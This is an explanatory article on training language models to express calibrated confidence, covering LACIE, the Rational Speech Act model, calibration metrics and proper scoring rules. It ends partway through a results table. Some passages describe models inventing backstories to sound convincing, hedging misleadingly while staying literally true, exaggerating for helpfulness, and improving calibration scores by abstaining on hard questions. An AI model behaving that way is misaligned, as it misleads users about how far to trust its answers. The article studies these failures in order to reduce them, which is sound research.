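# Training language models on a listener's response so that their answers are calibrated and do not mislead

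## Why train a speaker on what its listener concludes

Listener-aware training teaches a language model to answer questions so that people can accurately judge how far to trust each answer. Ordinary training scores an answer by whether it is correct, or by whether people prefer it to another answer. Listener-aware training scores it by how a listener, usually another language model, reacts after reading it. The approach borrows from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people interpret language in context, and takes methods for grading probabilities from the statistics of forecasting.

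*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) shows how Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered a trivia question before and after listener-aware training. The question was which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the Coolio song "Gangsta's Paradise", and the right answer is *Dangerous Minds*. Before the training, the model named *I'm Your Woman* without any sign of doubt. Afterwards, it guessed a Batman film and added that it was not too sure. A grader who checks only correctness would give both replies zero, but someone who does not know the answer will probably believe the first and look up the second.

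Models also invent backstories. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found replies that cited a memory of seeing a film in the theatre. Such a claim would have made the answer *I'm Your Woman* more convincing without making it correct. Models invent backstories for correct answers too. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the untrained model said December and claimed to remember reading about it in school.

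The *speaker* is the model that answers, and the *listener* is the person, or a model standing in for one, who interprets the answer. *Induced confidence* is the probability the listener assigns to an answer being correct after reading it. Explicit confidence markers, such as "I'm 60% sure" or "I think", raise or lower it openly. Implicit markers, such as tone, detail and backstory, do so without mentioning confidence. Even a bare statement has an effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied on replies beginning "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that expressed certainty.

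Listeners read so much into wording because they expect speakers to cooperate. The philosopher Paul Grice described these expectations in 1975 as four maxims: say as much as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), say what is true (quality), be relevant (relation), and avoid obscurity and ambiguity (manner). A listener who assumes that the speaker follows these maxims will take a specific detail as a sign that the speaker has grounds for it, but this inference is often wrong when the speaker is a language model.

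### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. If a listener is calibrated, then 70% of the answers to which they give a probability of 0.7 are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

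ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is a bin and N is the number of answers. Lower values are better. AUROC instead measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

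Suppose a speaker answers ten questions and gets six right. A listener assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five of the answers, of which four are right, and 0.5 to the other five, of which two are right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in both and the ECE is 0.10. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

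Now suppose the speaker attaches "I'm 60% sure" to every reply, and the listener takes it at its word.

| Listener's confidence in the ten answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers (four right), 0.5 for five (two right) | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 for each right answer, 0.49 for each wrong one | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Always stating 0.6 achieves perfect calibration, but the listener cannot tell which four answers to discard. Other calibration measures share this weakness with ECE. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always predicting the average earns a lower error than honest prediction on all previously known calibration measures. The last row of the table, taken from *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), shows the reverse case, in which the ranking is perfect but the values are useless as probabilities.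 Anyone judging a speaker therefore needs both the calibration and the ranking numbers. ECE values from different papers should also be compared with care, because the binning varies. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, for example, use nine unweighted bins and leave out replies that give no answer.

### Internal, stated and induced confidence

Researchers have tried to calibrate three different quantities: the probabilities the model internally assigns to the possible answers, the confidence it states in words or numbers, and the confidence the listener has after hearing the answer.

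A model's stated confidence can be much less well calibrated than its internal confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the two on a hard ten-choice test, where the main models studied got only 16% to 29% of the questions right. In every instruction-trained model, stated confidence had the higher expected calibration error (ECE), by 0.29 to 0.58. This gap looks fixable. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), refitting stated confidence to observed accuracy reduced its ECE from between 0.16 and 0.27 to below 0.04.

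In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with the model's default explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore had usable information about their own reliability, but most of it did not reach the listener.

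An honest statement of confidence helps convey that confidence to the listener, but the length of the explanation also affects what the listener concludes. In a further experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it. Matching the phrase to the model's internal probability narrowed the gap in both ECE and AUROC, though they simulated the matching by selecting from ratings they had already collected. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone. A speaker could therefore state a well-calibrated 60% and still push the listener's confidence to 80% by writing another paragraph.

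Listeners also disagree about what a statement of confidence means. Some participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) took a displayed confidence as the chance of being correct, others as agreement among sources, and others as a sign that the system had already checked its answer. Verbal expressions of confidence are no more reliable. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty and used them to interpret what models wrote. The ratings predicted which answers were correct better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. For GPT-4o on school mathematics they did worse than chance, so a listener would have done better to trust the answers that sounded less sure. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that the same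 bilingual people discount a hedge more readily in Japanese than in English.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) define a speaker as calibrated for a given listener if that listener makes calibrated forecasts after reading the speaker's text. They justify this definition by how people make decisions. A doctor who reads a generated clinical note, for example, chooses a treatment based on their own forecast of the diagnosis, so the model's internal probability matters only as far as it shapes that forecast.

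### Where the overconfidence comes from

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text of a large corpus, leaves the model's internal probabilities fairly well calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a simple reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the predictions, training should already have scaled them. They reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

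A calibrated pretrained model still makes errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Pretraining also gives the model no reason to hedge its doubtful answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that it provides no feedback on whether an answer was correct or how a listener took it.

Developers then train the model on preferences. The raw material is the *preference pair*, two responses to one prompt with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from such pairs to give the better response the higher score, by minimising

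−log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred response, y₂ the other one, R the score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The speaker next produces responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses the restraint that goes with this, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

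Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other directly, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model:

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

Here π is the speaker in training, π₀ is the frozen copy, and β is a constant that sets how close the speaker must stay to that copy. Whoever marks the better answer in each pair decides what the speaker learns. If they prefer the hedged Batman guess to the confident *I'm Your Woman*, and make similar choices across thousands of questions, the speaker learns to hedge when it is likely to be wrong.

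Reward models trained on ordinary preference data tend to penalise expressions of uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues examined several public datasets and found hedges in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the preferred ones. Although this difference is small, a reward model trained on the data penalised hedges heavily, with an average score of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect more directly by appending a high confidence score to one copy of a response and a low score to another. Reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the response.

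Rewarding a model only for correctness does not make it calibrated. Such a reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess scores the same as a known answer, and "I don't know" scores the same as a false one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. After training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37, the same as if a model with that accuracy had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

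### Proper scoring rules

A builder who wants honest probabilities needs a reward that honesty maximises. A scoring rule grades a probability against what actually happened, and it is *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Take the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is p, the expected penalty is

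p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest when q = p. The square matters. With a plain absolute difference as the penalty, someone whose true chance is 0.6 would expect to lose 0.48 by saying 0.6 and only 0.40 by saying 1, and would do best to exaggerate.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives a reward of log q if the answer is correct and log(1 − q) if it is wrong, so its penalty for confident error has no limit, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

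Proper scoring rules also avoid favoring a constant forecast over a more informative one, as ECE can. In the ten-answer example, the listener who always said 0.6 has the better ECE, but its average Brier penalty is 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the listener who said 0.9 or 0.5. Damani and colleagues apply a proper scoring rule to the speaker's stated confidence in its own answer, and Band and colleagues apply one to the listener's forecast.

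### What a builder has to decide

Someone building a listener-aware speaker first has to choose the listener. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 questions, and making about 100,000 judgements requires a model in place of human listeners. The model should react to wording as people do, but people interpret the same wording differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents the reading of a hedge as a distribution of probabilities across listeners instead of a single value.

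The builder must also choose which of the listener's responses to base the reward on. Whether the listener accepts or rejects an answer is simple to elicit, but this treats confidences of 0.55 and 0.99 alike, and the builder must decide whether believing a falsehood is worse than dismissing a truth. Asking the listener for a probability preserves the difference in confidence and allows a proper scoring rule. The reward can also depend on what the listener believes about the world after hearing the answer, which matters because a speaker can mislead with statements that are all true.

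Abstentions, such as "I don't know", are hard to handle in any of these schemes because they make no claim for the listener to judge probable or improbable. If the evaluation leaves them out, a speaker can improve its calibration figures by declining every hard question.

Finally, a speaker that does well with its simulated listener may only have learned that listener's quirks. Checking this requires human judges who don't already know the answers, because otherwise their verdicts would reflect their own knowledge rather than the speaker's wording. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked their judges whether they knew each answer and discarded the cases where they did, which left 79 of 100 replies from the original model and 78 of 100 from the trained one.

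## The Rational Speech Act model of a speaker who simulates a listener

To leave a listener with the right degree of confidence, a speaker has to predict how the listener will interpret each possible wording. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model describes this prediction mathematically. In the model, a speaker chooses words by simulating a listener, who in turn interprets words by simulating a speaker. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the model, and *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) generalized it.

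### Three layers of inference

The model starts with a *literal listener*, L0, who knows what words mean and nothing about why people choose them. On hearing an utterance u, L0 rules out every state of the world w in which u is false and keeps the rest in proportion to their prior probabilities P(w):

L0(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) · P(w)

Here ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values must be divided by their sum to become probabilities.

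The *pragmatic speaker*, S1, knows the true state and prefers utterances that would lead L0 to it:

S1(u | w) ∝ exp(α · [log L0(w | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, which might grow with its length or the rarity of its words. The speaker chooses almost at random among true utterances when the rationality parameter α is close to 0, and nearly always picks the best one when α is large. The term log L0(w | u) is the logarithmic score from forecasting, applied to the listener's probabilities, so the speaker's reward already uses a proper scoring rule.

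The *pragmatic listener*, L1, then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule, asking in which states such a speaker would have said u:

L1(w | u) ∝ S1(u | w) · P(w)

One could add a speaker who simulates L1, and so on, but people seem to stop early. Goodman and Frank report that participants in several experiments performed at chance when a game required deeper recursion, though about 15% of players in a more complex game showed signs of it.

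Frank and Goodman tested the model by showing people small sets of objects that varied in features such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue", and a third did the same for a word they did not know, which measured how much each object stood out by itself. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets about speakers and at 0.99 with the bets about listeners. Some of that fit came from easy cases where the model predicted 0 or 100, and without them the listener correlation fell to 0.87. How much an object stood out was, by itself, a poor predictor of the listeners' bets (a correlation of 0.19), so reasoning about the speaker accounted for most of the fit.

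### How a true hedge misleads

The same arithmetic applies to expressions of confidence. Suppose a speaker's confidence in an answer is low, middle or high, and the listener considers the three equally likely before hearing the speaker. "Possibly" is literally true at all three levels, "probably" at middle and high, and "certainly" only at high. In this example, α is 1 and all utterance costs are zero.

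A literal listener who hears "possibly" learns nothing and still assigns probability 1/3 to each confidence level. "Probably" rules out low confidence, so the listener assigns 1/2 to each of the other two.

A highly confident speaker can truthfully use any of the three words, and chooses "possibly", "probably" and "certainly" in the ratio 1/3 : 1/2 : 1, which gives probabilities of 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11. A speaker with middle confidence chooses "possibly" with probability 2/5 and "probably" with probability 3/5. A speaker with low confidence can truthfully say only "possibly".

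The pragmatic listener compares how readily each kind of speaker would have used the word:

L1(high | "possibly") = (2/11) / (1 + 2/5 + 2/11) = 10/87 ≈ 0.11

L1(high | "probably") = (3/11) / (3/5 + 3/11) = 5/16 ≈ 0.31

| Word | L0's belief in low / middle / high | Chance that a speaker at each level says it | L1's belief in low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| "possibly" | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 0.40 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.25 / 0.11 |
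| "probably" | 0 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 / 0.60 / 0.27 | 0 / 0.69 / 0.31 |
| "certainly" | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0.55 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

A speaker who is sure of an answer but says "possibly" therefore misleads the listener while telling the truth, and a grader who checks each statement for truth would find nothing wrong. The probability the listener assigns to the speaker being highly confident falls from 0.33 to 0.11 after the remark, so silence would have been more informative.

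The size of the effect depends on the kind of speaker the listener imagines. With α raised to 4, the listener expects a more exact choice of words, and the two probabilities drop to about 0.01 for "possibly" and 0.07 for "probably". Suppose instead that the speaker belongs to a profession that dislikes strong claims, which lowers the utility of saying "certainly" by log 4. The probabilities then rise to 0.18 and 0.43, because a hedge from a habitually cautious speaker is weaker evidence of doubt.

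Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) warn in *How to talk so AI will learn* that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong inferences. Anyone who applies the L1 calculation to an overconfident language model runs that risk.

### Speakers who know only part of the truth

The basic model gives the speaker complete knowledge, which a language model answering a hard question does not have. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, replace the speaker's utility with its expected value, given what the speaker has observed (k):

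S1(u | k) ∝ exp(α · Σ_w P(w | k) · log L0(w | u))

Suppose a speaker cannot tell whether middle or high confidence is warranted and gives each a probability of 1/2. "Probably" has an expected score of log 0.5, or −0.69, and "possibly" has −1.10. "Certainly" would make L0 give middle confidence a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so this speaker never says it. In general, the best utterance brings L0's probabilities closest to the speaker's own, which is roughly what a calibrated speaker should do.

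Listeners also adjust for how much the speaker knows. In an experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 50 people read short stories such as one about Laura, who had received three letters of a kind that almost always contained checks. Laura said she had looked at one, two or all three of them, and then said, "Some of the letters have checks inside." Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of checks. When Laura had looked at every letter, they bet much less on three checks than on two, because she would have said "all" if there had been three. When she had looked at only one or two letters, that difference disappeared.

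These comparisons leave out participants who did not accept the premise. Some suspected that Laura knew the contents of the unopened letters anyway, and people bet an average of $35 that she had complete knowledge after she had looked at two of the three. How a listener interprets a cautious word thus depends on how much they think the speaker knows. Someone who believes that a language model has read everything on a subject will probably take "some studies found an effect" to mean that others did not, even if the model merely fails to recall the rest.

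### Truthfulness against usefulness

People also speak to help others act, and this goal can conflict with accuracy. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues propose a speaker who values both accurate beliefs and good actions in the listener. They trace a long dispute over Grice's maxims of truthfulness and relevance to theories that considered only beliefs or only actions.

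Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, applied such a speaker to language models:

U = λ · U_helpful + (1 − λ) · U_honest

Honesty is +1 for a true utterance and −1 for a false one. Helpfulness is the average reward the listener gets by acting on the utterance, and λ sets the balance between honesty and helpfulness. The model played a tour guide advising tourists who had to pick one of three mushrooms. Each mushroom's value was the sum of the values of its colour and texture, and the guide could state a value for one feature.

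If spots are worth +1 and the best of the three mushrooms is the only spotted one, "Spots are +1" is true and helpful. "Green is +2" may be true but is useless, because none of the mushrooms is green. "Spots are +2" is false but can be more helpful than the truth, because the tourists choose somewhat erratically and a larger number makes them more likely to choose the spotted mushroom. For a moderately erratic tourist (a softmax parameter of 1), the exaggeration raises the chance of choosing correctly from 58% to 79%.

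Liu and colleagues tested seven models. Training on human feedback made models both more truthful and more helpful in the two pairs where they could compare a model before and after it. Asking models to reason before answering made them more helpful but often less truthful, and the fitted λ clearly shifted towards helpfulness in four of the seven. The trade-off was avoidable, since GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed truthful throughout and were generally helpful.

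Their honesty term covers only literal truth. The speaker who is sure but says "possibly" would score a full +1 on it, and would lose utility under U_helpful only if the listener then made a worse choice. The most helpful thing to say also depends on how far ahead the speaker looks. In the model of Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, a speaker who cares about the listener's next decision does best to say which mushroom to take, while one who cares about many later decisions does better to describe which features are valuable.

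*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is about Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. The paper replaces the honesty requirement in S1, that an utterance be true, with a rule about what a speaker is entitled to assert. Under a belief norm, speakers may assert only what they believe, and under a justification norm, only what their evidence supports. The justification norm is stricter for a model answering trivia questions, because it forbids stating a guess flatly even when the guess turns out to be right.

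Most of the twelve language models tested chose utterances by the belief norm. When asked what a person would say who had good evidence that a glass walkway was safe but did not believe it, they answered that the person could naturally assert that it was unsafe. The same models did not follow this norm when interpreting utterances. With reasoning switched on, they accepted the paradoxical sentence from between 27% and 58% of the kinds of speaker who, according to the models' own answers, would never say it, depending on the model family. A builder who uses one language model as both speaker and listener therefore cannot assume that it interprets utterances by simulating how it would speak itself.

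### Choosing among candidate sentences

With three words and three states, one can calculate every probability by hand, but ordinary language has too many possible sentences for that. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, therefore used one neural network to generate sentences and another to score them. Their speaker had to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a person could tell which was meant. If both scenes contain an owl in a hat but only one has a tree, "the owl is wearing a hat" doesn't help because it is true of both, while "the owl is sitting in the tree" identifies the scene with the tree.

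The method has three steps. A base speaker, trained on ordinary captions, draws a number of candidate descriptions of the target scene. A listener network reads each candidate and gives a probability that it refers to the target. The system then outputs the candidate with the highest score:

score(u) = S0(u | target)^λ · L0(target | u)^(1−λ)

S0 is the base speaker's own probability for the sentence, and λ here sets how much weight it gets. Without that term, the search might choose words that lead the listener network to the right scene but mean nothing to a person. People given these descriptions picked the right scene 81% of the time, compared with 69% for descriptions from an earlier system. In a separate test, accuracy rose with the number of candidates, from 66% with one to 75% with ten, 83% with a hundred and 85% with a thousand.

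Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, extended the method to multi-step instructions, choosing one sentence at a time. For a route down a hallway, the base speaker's instruction, which was to walk forward four times, was correct. The version that simulated a listener added that the destination was the intersection with the bare concrete hall, which helps someone who starts out facing the wrong way. Across four tasks, the share of instructions that people followed correctly rose by 12 to 46 percentage points.

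Modern language models write far better sentences unaided, but simulating a listener still helps them. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a party game in which a speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue. A listener then guesses the number from the clue. They had Qwen3 32B generate 32 candidate clues for each of 100 problems, and reweighted the clues by how likely a listener model was to recover the number. With a target of 60 between "short" and "long", the model's direct clue was "jeans", which people placed at 84 on average. Reweighting produced "novella", which they placed at 49. The table gives the average distance between guess and target, so lower is better.

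| Clue | People guessing | Llama3 70B guessing | Qwen3 32B guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.48 | 15.18 | 14.39 |
| Direct, reweighted | 11.92 | 9.87 | 7.66 |
| After reasoning | 14.23 | 12.74 | 12.25 |
| After reasoning, reweighted | 11.61 | 8.62 | 6.79 |
| Written by people | 8.98 | 8.54 | 9.85 |

Reweighting helped every kind of listener, including people, and it helped more than reasoning did. But the gain was smaller when the listener was less like the speaker. On direct clues, the gain was 6.7 points when Qwen3 32B guessed from its own clues, 5.3 when another model guessed and 3.6 when people did. Qwen3 32B guessed better from its own reweighted clues than from human ones, but people did worse with the reweighted clues, so a test using only the model as guesser would have suggested that it gives better clues than people do.

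Qiu and colleagues also applied RSA to guessing, but it did not significantly improve accuracy. They suspect the models' guesses were already too concentrated on a few values for reweighting to change them. Some models also compared alternative clues in their written reasoning without being told to, which would leave less for RSA to improve.

### Whether people do their share

In these games the speaker tries to say enough, but a speaker who simulates a listener may also leave out whatever the listener can work out. This fails if people don't make the inference, and they may be less likely to make it when the speaker is a machine. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, cite an earlier experiment in which people drew weaker inferences from an ambiguous message when they believed ChatGPT had written it, even though they rated ChatGPT's abilities highly.

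Das and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study with 114 people who monitored four delivery drones. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and showed a grid of 24 changing numbers, and participants had to click on any that became critical. Beforehand, a briefing covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. During the scene, a voice assistant gave alerts. For 56 participants, it named problems in full, in order of appearance, until it ran out of speaking time. For the other 58, an RSA-based planner tracked what the listener was likely to know and shortened the alerts accordingly, for example to "battery low" without the drone's number. Full alerts took 1.5 to 3 times as long to say as shortened ones.

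Participants caught 85.8% of problems with the planner and 78.5% without it. Nearly all of the gain came from scenes with the thin briefing, where detection rose from 74.5% to 86.0%. With the fuller briefing it rose from 82.4% to 85.7%, which was not statistically significant. Simulations with artificial listeners had predicted the opposite, that the planner would help most where listeners already knew most, since they could best fill in the rest of a short alert. The planner used the time it saved to announce problems that the briefing had left out. It announced 94% of these, compared with 38% for the ordinary assistant, and the thin briefing omitted more of them.

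People understood the short alerts well, and their first click afterwards was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29% that the words alone would have produced. But people who had worked with the planner were no more accurate than the others when reporting after each scene which values had been critical. A speaker can evidently improve what listeners do without improving what they believe, so a reward based on either is a poor substitute for a reward based on the other.

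The experiment has two limitations for anyone hoping to use the method elsewhere. The planner's announcements differed from the ordinary assistant's in content and timing as well as length, so the experiment cannot show that brevity alone produced the benefit. The planner also had access to the exact contents of each briefing, whereas a deployed assistant would have to estimate what its user knows.

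### From choosing answers to training the speaker

All of these systems use the listener at answering time and leave the speaker's weights unchanged. This makes it easy to replace the listener, for example with one that represents a beginner instead of an expert. Each answer takes more computation, however, since with 32 candidates the system must write and judge 32 sentences. Training uses the listener in advance to change the speaker's weights, so the speaker then needs to produce only one response. Fried and colleagues noted that earlier captioning systems had tried both approaches, and some had combined them.

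A model answering a trivia question does not know whether its answer is right, whereas the speaker in a reference game knows the target and can score each utterance by the probability the listener gives that target. To reweight candidate answers, the model would first need to estimate the probability that its answer is right, say 60%, and could then choose the wording that leaves the listener's confidence closest to 60%. Training can use an answer key instead, so the speaker can learn from thousands of graded examples when a confident tone is justified. Training also changes which sentences the speaker proposes. If a model almost never hedges, few of its candidates will contain hedges, and reweighting cannot add more.

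Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose to train the model, rewarding responses that a listener accepted when they were correct and rejected when they were incorrect. RSA inspired their method, but they did not apply it directly because an RSA listener chooses from a fixed set of interpretations. In the example above, someone had to list three levels of confidence and three words, and decide which words were true at which levels. Such a table does not cover an invented memory of seeing a film in the theatre, because the memory's literal meaning is compatible with any level of confidence in the answer. A language model acting as the listener can read the whole reply and return a probability of accepting it, so nobody has to specify in advance which cues count or what they mean.

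In RSA, one can trace why "possibly" lowers the listener's belief to 0.11, but a language model's reaction to a phrase has to be measured. The language model listener also stays fixed throughout training, so it doesn't adjust when the speaker begins to hedge more carefully. In RSA terms, the training produces an S1 that adapts to a learned L0, but it has no L1, a listener that accounts for how this particular speaker chooses words.

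## Rewarding right answers that are accepted and wrong answers that are rejected

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call their method LACIE, short for Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence. For every answer in the training data, they record whether it is right and whether a listener judging only its phrasing would accept it. They then train the speaker model to prefer answers that are right and accepted, or wrong and rejected.

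### Collecting answers and verdicts

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues sampled 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large general-knowledge dataset. Mistral-7B answered each question ten times, with enough randomness to make the replies differ. They asked the model for one or two sentences reflecting how confident it was and why it believed its answer was right. Asking for a reason probably explains some of the invented backstories, since a model has no memory of learning a fact but must still give a reason for believing it.

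A follow-up prompt with three worked examples extracted the short answer, usually one to three words, from each reply. An answer counted as right if it exactly matched a phrasing in the answer key. Every reply used for training contained an answer, so the speaker's training data had no examples of "I don't know".

The listener was again Mistral-7B, but with a different prompt. It was told to pretend to know nothing about the world, accept the answer if it sounded confident, reject it otherwise, and reply only "yes" or "no". The prompt included two examples about who wrote *Paradise Lost*, in which the listener accepts the answer of a speaker who is 100% sure and rejects that of a speaker who has no idea and guesses at random. The listener's probability of accepting was kept as the output.

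Mistral-7B failed to ignore its own knowledge when acting as the listener. When the speaker was the same model, the listener accepted most answers, apparently because it would have given the same ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore replaced the answer in each reply with a placeholder before the listener saw it. For example, "I'm sure it was Edmund Barton" became "I'm sure it was", followed by a note that the answer had been removed.

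The masking removes only exact matches and leaves the rest of the reply intact. If a reply names the wrong author of *Paradise Lost* but adds that he published the poem in 1667, the listener can still recognise that the date is correct. This is partly intended, since detail is one of the cues the listener should react to, but what the listener already knows can also affect its response.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues counted an answer as accepted if its probability exceeded the median over the training data, which was 0.66. Models differ in how much probability they tend to assign to "yes", and Llama3-8B, which they tried as a second listener, had a much higher median. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 would have accepted more than half of the replies with Mistral-7B as listener, and perhaps nearly all with Llama3-8B, leaving few rejected replies to learn from. The median splits the replies evenly whichever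 model is the listener. It also means that an accepted answer is one that sounds surer than the untrained speaker's typical reply, regardless of how often those replies are right.

### From four outcomes to five kinds of pair

Each reply now falls into one of four categories, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rank as follows:

(right, accepted) = (wrong, rejected) > (right, rejected) > (wrong, accepted)

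Suppose someone asks who the first prime minister of Australia was. The correct answer is Edmund Barton. The four replies below are adapted from an illustration in their paper, and the probabilities are made up.

| Reply | Answer | Probability of acceptance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I'm very sure that it was Edmund Barton." | right | 0.91 | accepted |
| B: "Edmund Barton. Confidence: 25%." | right | 0.35 | rejected |
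| C: "Alfred Deakin. I know because I read his biography." | wrong | 0.88 | accepted |
| D: "Maybe Alfred Deakin? I'm only guessing." | wrong | 0.22 | rejected |

Four replies make six pairs. A and D are tied, so that pair has no winner, and five remain:

| Preferred | Over | Lesson for the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Sound sure of a right answer |
| D | C | Sound doubtful about a wrong answer |
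| A | C | If you sound sure, be right |
| B | C | A doubtful truth beats a confident falsehood |
| D | B | If you sound doubtful, be wrong |

The last lesson follows from judging each reply by whether the listener is right to accept or reject the answer, though it looks perverse. The listener correctly rejects a wrong answer after D, but mistakenly rejects a right one after B.

A question contributes pairs only if its ten replies fall into categories of different rank. If Mistral-7B answers correctly and confidently all ten times, the question contributes none. Some kinds of pair were much more common than others, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cut each of the five kinds down to the size of the rarest, which had 2,757 pairs. This left 13,785 pairs for training.

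Even with this balancing, the data favour caution. The more doubtful reply is preferred in two kinds of pair (D over C and B over C) and the more confident one in only one (A over B), so 5,514 pairs favour sounding doubtful and 2,757 favour sounding sure. Also, 5,514 pairs favour a right answer over a wrong one, and 2,757 favour the reverse.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then trained the speaker on these pairs with DPO. To save memory, they used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights in compressed form and trains small matrices added to them. Training ran for at most 250 steps. At intervals they had the speaker answer held-out questions, and they used the listener's verdicts to choose which version of the model to keep.

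They trained Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B this way, each in a base version, which has only been pretrained, and a chat version, which has also been trained to follow instructions. By their description, Mistral-7B generated the training replies in all the experiments. If so, the Llama models learned from another model's successes and failures, and a question that is hard for Mistral-7B may be easy for Llama3-70B, which is ten times its size.

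### Results with the simulated listener

As a baseline, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a speaker in the same way but on correctness alone, preferring any right reply to any wrong one regardless of the listener's response. This training never compares A with B or C with D, so it changes the wording only where wording correlates with correctness.

The table gives results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, with Mistral-7B as the listener throughout. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepts. Each cell lists results for the untrained model, the model trained on correctness alone, and the model trained with LACIE.

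| Speaker | AUROC | ECE (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 0.54 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.15 / 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.52 / 0.55 |
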